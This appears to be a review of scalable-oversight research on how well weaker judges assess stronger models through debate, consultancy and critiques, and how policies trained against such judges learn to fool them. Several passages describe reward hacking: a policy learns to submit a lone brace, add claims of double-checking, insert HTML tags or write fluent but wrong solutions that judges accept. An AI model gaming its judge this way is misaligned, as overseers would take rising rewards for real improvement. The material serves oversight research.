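Wang and colleagues suggest that voting could extend to open-ended text if there were a good measure of whether two responses agree. Some later methods group responses by meaning and reward those in larger groups. But someone or something has to decide which responses mean the same, and any mistakes affect the reward. Numbers are easy to compare, but two pieces of advice may agree on what to do and disagree on when it would be dangerous.

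Agreement is also weaker evidence on such tasks. Twenty essays by the same model may recommend the same policy because that view was common in its training data, and more essays would only repeat the bias. Answers can disagree without any of them being wrong. If a person could reasonably accept a new job or stay in their current one, rewarding agreement would train the model to recommend whichever option it already suggests more often.

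## What makes the judge weaker than the model it judges

A program cannot take a majority vote among proofs or essays, so overseeing such work requires a judge that reads it. In an oversight experiment, the judge has to be worse at the task than the model it judges, because otherwise it could do the work itself. Researchers create this difference in several ways, and their choice affects how well the result applies to people overseeing superhuman systems.

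### Ways to weaken a judge

Researchers create an information gap by withholding from the judge evidence that the other models can see, so the judge doesn't have to be less capable. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used a version of Llama 3 with only 8 billion parameters for the debaters and the much stronger GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The debaters' only advantage was that they could read a story the judge could not.

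In a capability gap, the judge sees the same evidence as the model but reasons less well. It may be a smaller or older model, or a person without the relevant training. For example, a small model may read every line of a faulty count of the divisors of 360 without noticing that the solver forgot to add 1 to each exponent.

Researchers can also weaken a capable judge by limiting its time, its written reasoning or the number of words it may read. Bowman and colleagues, for example, gave participants only five minutes with a long story.

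An information gap, a capability gap and a time limit each resemble part of the position of a person facing a superhuman system. The system will know far more than any person, may follow arguments that people cannot, and will write more than people have time to read.

The capability gap is the hardest to close. A judge that lacks information can read the missing text, and one that is short of time can be given more, but neither helps a judge that has read the whole proof and still can't tell whether it is valid. A strong model also keeps its knowledge when its information or time is restricted. If it must answer at once, it may still remember how to count divisors and recognize that a critic is right, which a model that never learned the method can't do.

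### A story that the judge cannot read

The best-known experiments with an information gap use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard questions about science fiction stories. Most people given 45 seconds with the story had answered these questions wrong, while everyone given unlimited time had answered correctly. For each question, the experiment kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.

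Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The two debaters read the story, and each defended one answer. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. The judge gave a probability for each answer after every round and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was:

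score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued

A judge who continued twice and ended with 80% on the correct answer would score −0.32 − 0.10 = −0.42, while one who stopped immediately at 50% would score −1. The penalty for continuing helped preserve the information gap, because in an unlimited debate the debaters could have quoted the entire story. They revealed 3.5% of it on average.

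Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, in which a single expert defended the wrong answer half of the time. The judges had almost no prior knowledge to draw on, since in 91% of the debates their initial probabilities were between 45% and 55%. Michael and colleagues estimated that the highest possible accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers in the key.

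Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were then right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. When human consultants defended the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

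Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used another copy of the model to select the most persuasive one. Both models and people acted as judges:

| Help for the judge | Accuracy of model judge | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
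| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

When the model judge could read the story itself, it got 92.5% right. The debate therefore closed well over half of the gap that hiding the text had created.

### Why verified quotes help

A judge who hasn't read the story cannot tell whether a debater has invented part of the plot. The opponent can object, but then the judge has only one debater's word against the other's. In both experiments, software confirmed that a quote appeared in the story, so the judge could rely on the quote without trusting the person or model that chose it.

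Khan and colleagues tested how much this mattered by letting the experts use only quotes, only arguments, or both. The model judge was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotes lowered its accuracy because the arguments helped the expert defending the wrong answer. This held for both debate and consultancy.

The opponent still helped by finding the right passages. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of judges' mistakes in human consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the other side has a strong incentive to quote that evidence.

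Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate helps less on QuALITY when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the benefit came from retrieving evidence rather than from helping the judge evaluate arguments.

A mathematics problem usually has nothing comparable to quote, because the judge already sees the whole question. Software can confirm that a critic copied the third line of a solution accurately, but the dispute is about whether that line follows from the second. Khan and colleagues suggest that debates about mathematics may need access to simulators instead. A program that lists the divisors of 360 would settle the example, but it would leave the judge with nothing to decide.

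### Nine tasks with different gaps

Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared information gaps and capability gaps in one study. They drew 128 two-choice questions from each of nine tasks:

| Group | Tasks | What only the debaters see |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY, BoolQ (questions about Wikipedia articles), GPQA with an expert's explanation | The story, article or explanation |
| Closed | GSM8K, MMLU, GPQA, TruthfulQA, PrOntoQA (artificial logic puzzles) | Nothing |
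| Images | MMMU (college-level questions with pictures) | Nothing |

GPQA appears in two versions, so the same kind of science question could test both gaps. The debaters could quote an expert's explanation of the correct answer in one version and had to rely on their own knowledge in the other.

For the mathematics task, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 32 short Python programs for each GSM8K problem. The researchers ran the programs and picked one that gave the answer in the key and one that did not. They could only use problems that the model got right at least once and wrong at least once, which presumably excluded the easiest ones. Gemini 1.0 Pro was also one of the judges, so it had to recognize its own mistakes.

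The debaters and consultants were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The six protocols were the judge answering alone, the judge answering with the text in view, and assigned and open versions of both consultancy and debate. In open debate, one debater defends the answer the model would give, and the other has to oppose it. The study took about five million model calls.

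The paper shows the GSM8K accuracies only in charts. Its significance tests pool the five closed tasks, so the results for mathematics are mixed with those for science, logic and general knowledge. This is how judges did with assigned debate, compared with answering alone:

| Judge | Hidden text | Closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
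| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The one positive result on the closed tasks is weak evidence. Its p-value of 0.037 is the probability of a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. With four judges, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be about 14% even if debate had no effect, assuming the tests were independent.

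Kenton and colleagues (2024) consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters on the closed tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the only judge that could process images, so the image task did not test a capability gap. If Kenton and colleagues are right, debate gave weaker judges a small benefit or none when the judges had the same evidence as the debaters.

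Debate beat assigned consultancy on the closed tasks, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant defends the wrong answer half of the time. On tasks where the text was normally hidden from the judge, every judge did best when it could read the text itself. Even Gemma 7B did better with a whole article than with a debate about it between two much stronger models.

Some failures show why an argument is less useful to a judge than a quote. The researchers read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong side. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case. If a judge as capable as the debaters can miss a correct objection, a weaker one probably will too.

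Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged more accurately when stronger, more persuasive models debated on tasks where it lacked the text, but the debaters' strength made little difference on the closed tasks. The researchers suggest that a judge depends more on what debaters tell it when it cannot look at the evidence.

The judges normally had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Letting them reason first gave no consistent benefit across the groups of tasks and sometimes lowered accuracy, even though the restriction seems a severe handicap for mathematics. Kenton and colleagues (2024) suspect that weaker judges that reason for themselves pay less attention to the debaters' better arguments. They also note that developers train models to answer questions much more than to judge debates, so judges trained for the role might benefit more from reasoning.

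### When the stronger model chooses its own answer

Assigning a model an answer to defend is artificial, since a model in use would normally argue for the answer it prefers. In open consultancy, where the model chooses its answer, the judges found Gemini 1.5 Pro equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong.

Suppose that a judge accepts 90% of the consultant's answers, whether they are right or wrong. If the consultant is right 84% of the time, as on the closed tasks, the judge's accuracy is 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1, or 77%, even though it detects only one in ten of the consultant's errors and its Matthews correlation coefficient is 0. If its verdicts were used as a training reward, right and wrong answers would receive the same average reward, so the policy would learn nothing about which were correct.

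In open debate, judges followed the stronger model's choice less often than in open consultancy. They were somewhat less accurate when that choice was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. Because the stronger model was usually right, the weaker judges on closed tasks were less accurate overall in open debate. An experimenter who looked only at overall accuracy would therefore prefer open consultancy, even though judges catch fewer errors with it.

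For this comparison, the researchers selected the assigned debates and consultancies in which the model happened to be defending the answer it would have chosen, rather than running new sessions. They also think the questions Gemini 1.5 Pro got wrong were harder than average. The judges may therefore have done poorly on those questions partly because the questions were hard, and not only because the consultant was persuasive. A real overseer would have the same problem, because a strong model would tend to make errors on questions that the overseer also finds hard.

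### A judge that can solve the problem itself

An experiment with a capability gap stops testing oversight when the judge can solve nearly all the problems alone. If a judge answers 124 of 128 questions correctly without help, a debate can add at most four correct verdicts. Even if the debate corrects two of the four errors, accuracy rises by only 1.6 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

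This kind of saturation can also make a protocol look excellent. If researchers report only the judge's accuracy after a debate, the figure is close to 100%, but most of that comes from the judge solving the problems itself. The judge Wells and colleagues used was nearly perfect on MATH from the start.

A judge can also be too weak, as Gemma 7B apparently was. A useful judge fails on many of the problems but can follow a good explanation of them. This combination is increasingly hard to find in mathematics because current models have mastered most published problem sets. When Elasky and colleagues looked for tasks to test debate on, they found that most benchmarks were saturated or had unreliable labels, and chose programming problems and visual puzzles instead.

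Experimenters who want to stay with mathematics can use harder problems, whose answer keys contain errors, or keep the familiar ones and use an old or small judge. But a strong policy makes few mistakes on familiar problems, so researchers may have to assign it wrong answers to defend. Private problems at the right level avoid some of these difficulties, but other researchers cannot examine them.

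Proofs should remain useful for longer, because they have no final answer for the judge to compare with its own. Even a judge that can prove the theorem may accept a proof with a missing case.

### An older model as the judge

Kenton and colleagues (2026) argue that a weaker model is a realistic judge, because developers could naturally use each generation of models to judge the next one in training. In their experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged a model of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash class. If developers do this, the experiment is a small example of the real process, and its relevance doesn't depend on assuming that a weak model resembles a person.

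The gap in that experiment was modest. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems. The policy started slightly below that, overtook the judge after a little training, and reached about 75% under debate. A gap of eight percentage points may well be typical of successive models, and it means the judge can already solve most of the problems the policy can, presumably by similar methods.

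A person judging a superhuman system may be in a very different position. Kenton and colleagues (2024) expect such systems to exceed people in many respects at once, including mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and call it a key uncertainty whether people will be able to follow the arguments at all. A proof that depends on concepts no human has developed differs from an AIME problem in more than its success rate. Michael and colleagues similarly warn that their hidden stories represent only a limited kind of expertise, and that differences in reasoning or persuasion might have other effects.

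People and weak models also make different mistakes. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, people judged debates more accurately than models did. The people were underconfident, while the models were overconfident and favoured longer arguments. These people had passed a selection test and practised for weeks, so others might do worse. However, the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also suggests that debate helps people more than weaker models. Experiments with weak model judges may therefore underestimate how much debate would help people.

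These experiments could also overestimate how well oversight works. Two models from the same developer have probably learned from much of the same data and may share misconceptions, so the judge could accept an error that a person would question. In mathematics, the answer key would expose such an error, but on a task without a key, it could pass from each generation of models to the next.

Using an older model as the judge makes most sense when training needs millions of verdicts, more than people could ever supply. An experiment with a small gap between the two models is a reasonable test of that use. But developers would still have to decide whether to trust the first judge, and later whether its successors are still trustworthy. If people make those decisions, the relevant gap is the larger one between them and the newest model, which an experiment with two successive models does not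 measure.

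## Debate and consultancy as aids to a judge

A weak judge might assess a solution more accurately if it also saw another model's argument about it. Researchers can test this without training any model by showing the judge a solution with and without the argument and comparing its verdicts with the answer key. In mathematics the argument has sometimes helped, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on what the judge sees in the comparison.

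### What debate has to beat

Early experiments mostly compared debate with assigned consultancy, which is easy to beat because in half of the trials the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer. A more capable consultant can mislead the judge more, because it also defends wrong answers better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites experiments in which judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

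Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, tested several protocols on 100 GSM8K problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plausible wrong answer to each problem. Stronger models, some with a calculator, then argued for the right or the wrong answer, and GPT-4o-mini gave the answers probabilities. The measure, called the agent score difference, shows how much a model gains by arguing for the truth. In the version used for the results, it simplifies to:

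agent score difference = 2 × (probability given to the right answer when a model argues for it − probability given to the wrong answer when a model argues for it)

| Help for the judge | Agent score difference | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One argument | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Assigned consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |

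Debate beat consultancy by 50 points or more, but beat a judge working alone by only 7 to 9. Consultancy also did much worse than a single argument, although the judge hears only one side in both. The researchers think the judge became easier to manipulate when it could question the consultant. The consultant also had different instructions, so the questioning may not fully explain the result.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in a similar position to a judge in consultancy. Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) recommended the open form, where the model chooses which answer to defend, as the baseline for debate research. If the truth is easier to argue for, a model trained to be convincing gets more reward by choosing the truth, even if it would rather deceive the judge. Open consultancy also suits mathematics,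 because the model can do a long calculation and defend whatever it finds. A model with an assigned answer has a reason to avoid the calculation, because the calculation might show that the answer is wrong.

In a reply to Roger's post, a researcher from the earlier debate experiments defended assigning wrong answers half the time, because otherwise a judge could score well by deferring to a model that is usually right. Another commenter doubted that the truth is always easier to defend before a weak judge. A model can write plausible arguments both that √3 is rational and that it is irrational. A judge who reads only one of these arguments may accept it, whichever it is, but reading both requires comparing them.

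Comparing the judge's verdicts with and without the added argument avoids both problems. The judge reads the same solution each time, so any change in its verdicts comes from the argument.

### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues included this comparison in their May 2026 study of programming problems and visual puzzles. One model, the proposer, writes a solution. The same model, acting as the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct, after reading one of the following:

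| Format | What the judge reads |
|---|---|
| Bare solution | The proposer's solution |
| Consultancy | The solution and the proposer's further defence of it |
| Single critique | The solution and the critic's opening statement |
| Debate | The solution, the critic's opening statement and later speeches by both sides |

They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages one score for correct solutions and one for wrong solutions:

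F1 for correct solutions = 2 × true acceptances ÷ (2 × true acceptances + false acceptances + false rejections)

F1 for wrong solutions = 2 × true rejections ÷ (2 × true rejections + false acceptances + false rejections)

In the invented experiment with 200 problems, the judge's F1 was 0.87 for correct solutions and 0.65 for wrong ones, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.76. A judge that accepted every solution would be right 70% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.41 because its F1 for wrong solutions would be zero.

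Macro-F1 was 0.14 to 0.16 higher with debate than with consultancy for three of the five pairs of models, with no clear difference for the other two. Elasky and colleagues conclude that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of only summarizing them.

For example, one program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The critic argued that the smallest possible total for n nodes is 2n − 1, while the program accepted any total from n upwards. The judge, Qwen3.5-35B, then tried three nodes and a total of 3. The program accepted this input, although a tree with three nodes has a total of at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. Without the critic, the same judge tried only the examples in the problem and one trivial case, and accepted the program.

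Another judge, gpt-oss-20B, accepted a program that gave the wrong output for n = 0, although the critic had named that case. The judge's table of checks described a special rule for 0 that the program did not contain.

To measure how often judges did their own checking, the researchers had Claude Opus read a sample of transcripts. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic and 16% to 31% with one. The pairs that benefited from debate had rates of at least 91% in debates. Neither condition held for the two pairs that did not benefit, so the study cannot show whether either condition matters by itself. Nobody has checked Claude's labels against human labels.

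### Three pairs of models on olympiad-level problems

Elasky and colleagues initially excluded mathematics because of problems with final-answer labels. In one pilot debate, the critic approved a wrong answer of 300 to a problem about distributing candy. In another, the answer was right, but the critic accepted an unproven claim that the whole solution depended on.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics after all. They pooled three sets of final-answer problems: IMO-AnswerBench, UCMO and OlymMATH-Hard. They had corrected many of the labels in IMO-AnswerBench, and they rejected Omni-MATH because its answers were too unreliable. The table gives the judge's macro-F1.

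| Proposer and critic / judge | Problems | Bare solution | Consultancy | Single critique | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 738 | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 721 | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 745 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The judge did better with debate than with consultancy for all three pairs, by 15.5, 6.4 and 3.4 points. Compared with showing the judge the solution alone, debate improved its results by 4.9 points for the first pair but worsened them by 0.4 for the second and 5.0 for the third. About two thirds of the 15.5-point difference arose because the judge did worse with the proposer's defence than with the solution alone.

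On mathematics problems, the defence lowered the score by 7 to 11 points for all three pairs. On programs and puzzles it lowered the score much less, if at all, and for one pair it raised the score by almost 5 points. This may be because a solution to a mathematics problem already contains its argument, so a defence adds mostly persuasion. The answer to a visual puzzle is only a grid of colours, so an explanation of the rule behind it gives the judge something new to test.

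Elasky and colleagues count gpt-oss on mathematics among the pairs that debate helps, but debate helps there only compared with consultancy. A developer who wanted verdicts from gpt-oss-20B could show it the solution alone and skip the critic. Only the larger Qwen pair provides some evidence that critiques help on mathematics, and a single critique did slightly better there than a full debate. Kenton and colleagues (2026) mention a similar result by Gould and colleagues, who found that critiques improved accuracy but optimizing the critic added little.

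### The dispute over macro-F1

Julian Michael, who led the experiments with hidden stories and human debaters, objected to the format in the comments on the update. He argued that a critic who is free to agree helps with grading, but that scalable oversight needs tests in which the models are real adversaries. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format is not adversarial and plan to train models in both kinds of debate.

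Michael also objected that macro-F1 might favour debate even if the judge were guessing. If half of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts solutions at random gets a macro-F1 of 0.50 when it accepts half of them and about 0.40 when it accepts 90%. Michael's comment put the second figure at 0.18, which overstates the effect. Consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree, so debate could score higher without helping the judge to reason.

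Elasky and colleagues replied that accuracy has the opposite bias. A judge that accepted every puzzle answer by Claude Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time without using the arguments. With the larger Qwen pair on programming, the judge accepted 79.0% of solutions after debates and 86.4% after consultancies. Elasky and colleagues calculated that guessing at those rates would give macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of 1 point, while the actual difference was 14 points. They did not report this calculation for mathematics.

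They also recalculated the results with a measure that is zero for any judge that guesses, whatever share of solutions it accepts:

Youden's J = share of right solutions accepted − share of wrong solutions accepted

The judge in the invented experiment has a J of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. If its verdicts were used as training rewards of 1 and 0, a right solution would receive 0.5 more on average than a wrong one. The agent score difference in the GSM8K experiment is twice J, calculated from probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts.

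*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by either Youden's J or balanced accuracy, which equals (J + 1) ÷ 2. Unlike macro-F1, neither measure changes with the share of solutions that are right. In the paper's simulations, balanced accuracy identified the best of three judges 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 and 67.5% for ordinary accuracy.

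For mathematics, the gains from debate over consultancy were as follows, in percentage points for the two accuracy columns, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Judge | Macro-F1, in hundredths | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 15.5 | 2.5 (1.0 to 4.1) | 6.3 (3.2 to 9.5) |
| gpt-oss-20B | 6.4 | 5.0 (1.8 to 8.1) | 5.8 (2.6 to 9.2) |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.4 | 1.5 (−0.5 to 3.4) | 2.3 (−0.8 to 5.2) |

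The first two judges therefore improved, and guessing cannot explain the gains. But the gain for Qwen3.5-35B looks much smaller on measures other than macro-F1. Its accuracy rose by 2.5 points, or about 18 more correct verdicts on 738 problems. On programming, its balanced accuracy and macro-F1 both rose by about 14 points. Michael's concern therefore seems more justified for mathematics than for the programming problems on which Elasky and colleagues tested it.

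### Consultants that may change their minds

In a different protocol, the stronger models try to settle their disagreement before the judge decides. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two different models answer each question independently. For up to five turns, they look for the claim their disagreement depends on, and each can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge then reads the discussion.

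The questions came from GPQA, which covers biology, physics and chemistry; SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate subjects; and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. The last two presumably include some mathematics, but Jiang and colleagues do not report it separately, so their results are only indirect evidence about mathematics.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
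| Debate with fixed answers | 49.2% |
| Judge reads two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The better consultant alone | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points, but an overseer who always followed the better consultant would have done slightly better. Each pair of consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of its cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, adopted the shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The judge therefore contributed almost nothing to these results, which mainly measure how often the consultants agreed on the right answer.

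In one version of their experiment, Jiang and colleagues used consultants who were each initially right on about half of the questions, so following either one would score around 50%. Discussion between the consultants sometimes improved on this. Disagreement resolution scored 66% to 77% on GPQA and 60% to 67% on SuperGPQA, but only 34% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did worst there, often agreeing on the wrong answer.

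Jiang and colleagues also made the task easier by using the answer key to keep only questions on which exactly one consultant was right. On a mathematics problem with a free-form answer, two models can give different wrong answers, or agree on a wrong answer and have nothing to resolve. An overseer without a key could not filter out these cases.

### Reasoning or deference

A judge can reach a better verdict because a critique helped it find an error, or because it trusted a critic that was usually right. Either way, the verdict gets the same score when checked against the answer key.

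Some of the evidence from Elasky and colleagues suggests that judges deferred to the critic. For the three pairs that benefited in the May study, the judge's macro-F1 with a critique was within 3 points of the critic's own. The researchers also replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge on the programming problems with the stronger Qwen3.5-122B. Without a critique, the stronger judge's macro-F1 was much higher (0.801 compared with 0.661), but with a single critique the two judges scored 0.847 and 0.846. If the judges had mainly been reasoning about the critique, the stronger one should probably have made better use of it. However, the stronger judge was the same model as the critic, so it may have had little to learn from the critique.

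The high rates of checking do not rule this out, because a judge can work through several examples and still choose the cases, or the conclusion, that the critic suggested. The judge's instructions also affected the results. When the researchers removed instructions that told Qwen3.5-35B to be sceptical and construct its own checks, its score on bare solutions rose from 0.661 to 0.746, while its score with a critique stayed the same. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell by about half, to 7.3 points, so part of the original gain came from a prompt that had lowered the judge's score when it worked without a critic.

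In the June update, Elasky and colleagues compared verdicts after right and wrong critiques. The judge's recall, a measure of how often it classified solutions correctly, was:

| Judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.78 | 0.52 |

They conclude that the judges were probably approving the critic's view much of the time. However, judges who always deferred would have had an accuracy of 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong, so these judges must sometimes have overruled a mistaken critic. The critics also tended to be wrong on harder problems, where a judge working alone would do worse too. A clearer test would give the judge the same solution once with a sound critique and once with a deliberately faulty one.

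Deferring to the critic can still improve the judge's verdicts if the critic is honest and better than the judge. But the critic then does most of the overseeing, and in these experiments it is the same model that wrote the solution. It may miss its own errors, and a judge that defers to it will miss them too. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the critic and the judge on a small labelled sample before relying on debate. In mathematics, the answer key supplies those labels. Without reliable labels, an overseer could not tell whether following the critic made the verdicts better or worse.

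## Training a model against its judge

In most of the debate and consultancy experiments described so far, the judge read solutions from models that had not been trained on its verdicts. When those verdicts become a training reward, the model learns to write whatever the judge accepts, correct or not. A judge that makes few mistakes on ordinary solutions may then make many on the trained model's solutions. On mathematics problems, researchers can detect this by checking the model's answers against the answer key to see whether its accuracy rises along with its reward.

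### Why an accurate judge can fail in training

Suppose the judge in the invented experiment accepts 95% of the wrong solutions that end by claiming everything was double-checked, and 40% of all other wrong solutions. If one wrong solution in 100 contains such a claim, the overall false acceptance rate is just under 41%, so a test on ordinary solutions would hardly reveal the weakness. In training, though, wrong solutions with the claim receive more reward than those without it, so the policy learns to add it. Even if the judge stays the same, its false acceptance rate rises to 95% once every wrong solution contains the claim.

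A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes tries it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore predict which trick a policy will exploit first from what they call exposure:

exposure = attempts per training step × share of attempts that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

The judges had the easy task of comparing the policy's answer with the correct one. One judge was about 98% accurate on ordinary answers but accepted a lone "{" as the correct answer to 63% of the problems. The policy learned to exploit some trick in 12 of the 36 main training runs, and the first trick it exploited always had the highest exposure. That trick was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of the 12 runs, so testing the judge alone would have been a poor way to predict which trick the policy would exploit first. The policy rarely used these tricks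 on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers had to teach them to it first. Without this preparation, it exploited none of them within 300 steps.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, those the policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. The training method, GRPO, has the policy attempt each problem several times and scores each attempt relative to the others. If the judge accepts only one attempt out of eight, that attempt scores about 2.5, whereas if it accepts six, each of them scores about 0.5. On a hard problem, a trick is often the only attempt the judge accepts, so training reinforces it strongly. This is a problem for oversight because overseers most need help on hard problems.

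### Rising acceptance without rising accuracy

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K against judges that saw the problem and the solution but not the answer. These are four of the 12 combinations, with results on held-out problems before training and after 150 steps:

| Judge | Policy size | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are right |
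|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

The strongest judge accepted a solution that correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added these up to 31 instead of 41. A fluent solution with a mistake in the last line was enough to fool the judge, without any special symbols.

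Wang also trained both policies on the answer key. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so it had failed to improve under the judges because of their verdicts. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with the key, so the judges' verdicts explain why its accuracy fell in some runs but not why it failed to rise in the others.

An overseer without the answer key would see only the rising acceptances and might think the policy was improving. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, reports a similar case in which models trained on their own judgments of GSM8K solutions. The share of solutions that passed rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%.

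Some remedies change the training method instead of the judge. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a policy learned to fool a small judge on GSM8K by adding extra brackets and HTML tags. The training gradient grew when the hacking began. Penalizing large gradients prevented the most severe hacking, as did penalizing the policy for moving too far from the original model.

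### Training with an opponent

Kenton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic could protect the judge during training. They prompted one policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, to play two roles. The solver, Alice, wrote a solution to an AIME-like problem, and the critic, Bob, read it and wrote a short critique. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite then judged whether the solver's final answer was correct. The judge stayed frozen, unlike in prover-verifier training, where the checker learns too. Both players could reason at length in private, but the judge saw only their visible responses.

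The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward r was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r, so six favourable verdicts gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Apart from penalties for breaking format and length rules, each player could gain only if the other lost. The critic exists only to make the reward more accurate. After training, developers would keep only the solver's first response, as Kenton and colleagues explain in a blog post.

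The researchers compared debate with an RLAIF baseline, in which the judge read only the solution, and with RLVR on the answer key. They trained on half of the problems and validated on the other half. To see whether the policy was exploiting the judge, they tracked the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness.

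The judge in the invented experiment began with an MCC of 0.53. Suppose that after some training the policy solves 130 of the 200 problems instead of 140, and the judge accepts 128 of the right solutions and 63 of the 70 wrong ones. The judge then accepts almost 96% of all solutions, up from 75%, while the policy's accuracy has dropped from 70% to 65% and the judge's MCC to 0.19.

The MCC can also fall because the policy improves, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. With those error rates, the MCC would be 0.33 if the policy solved 190 of the 200 problems. But this effect is negligible while accuracy stays between 65% and 75%, roughly the range between the start and the peak of the main debate runs.

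In the baseline, reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and accuracy peaked early and then declined. With debate, the MCC remained stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training method | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| RLAIF baseline | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| RLVR | 77.3% |

With one more decimal place, the performance gap recovered is:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 = 0.45

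Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting plateau more important than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training the baseline. Comparing the peaks favors the baseline, since the researchers used the answer key to find them.

These figures come from only eight training runs: three for the baseline, with different random seeds, four for debate, with different word limits or prompts, and one for RLVR. The gap recovered would have been 57% if RLVR's peak had been a point lower, and 37% if it had been a point higher. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

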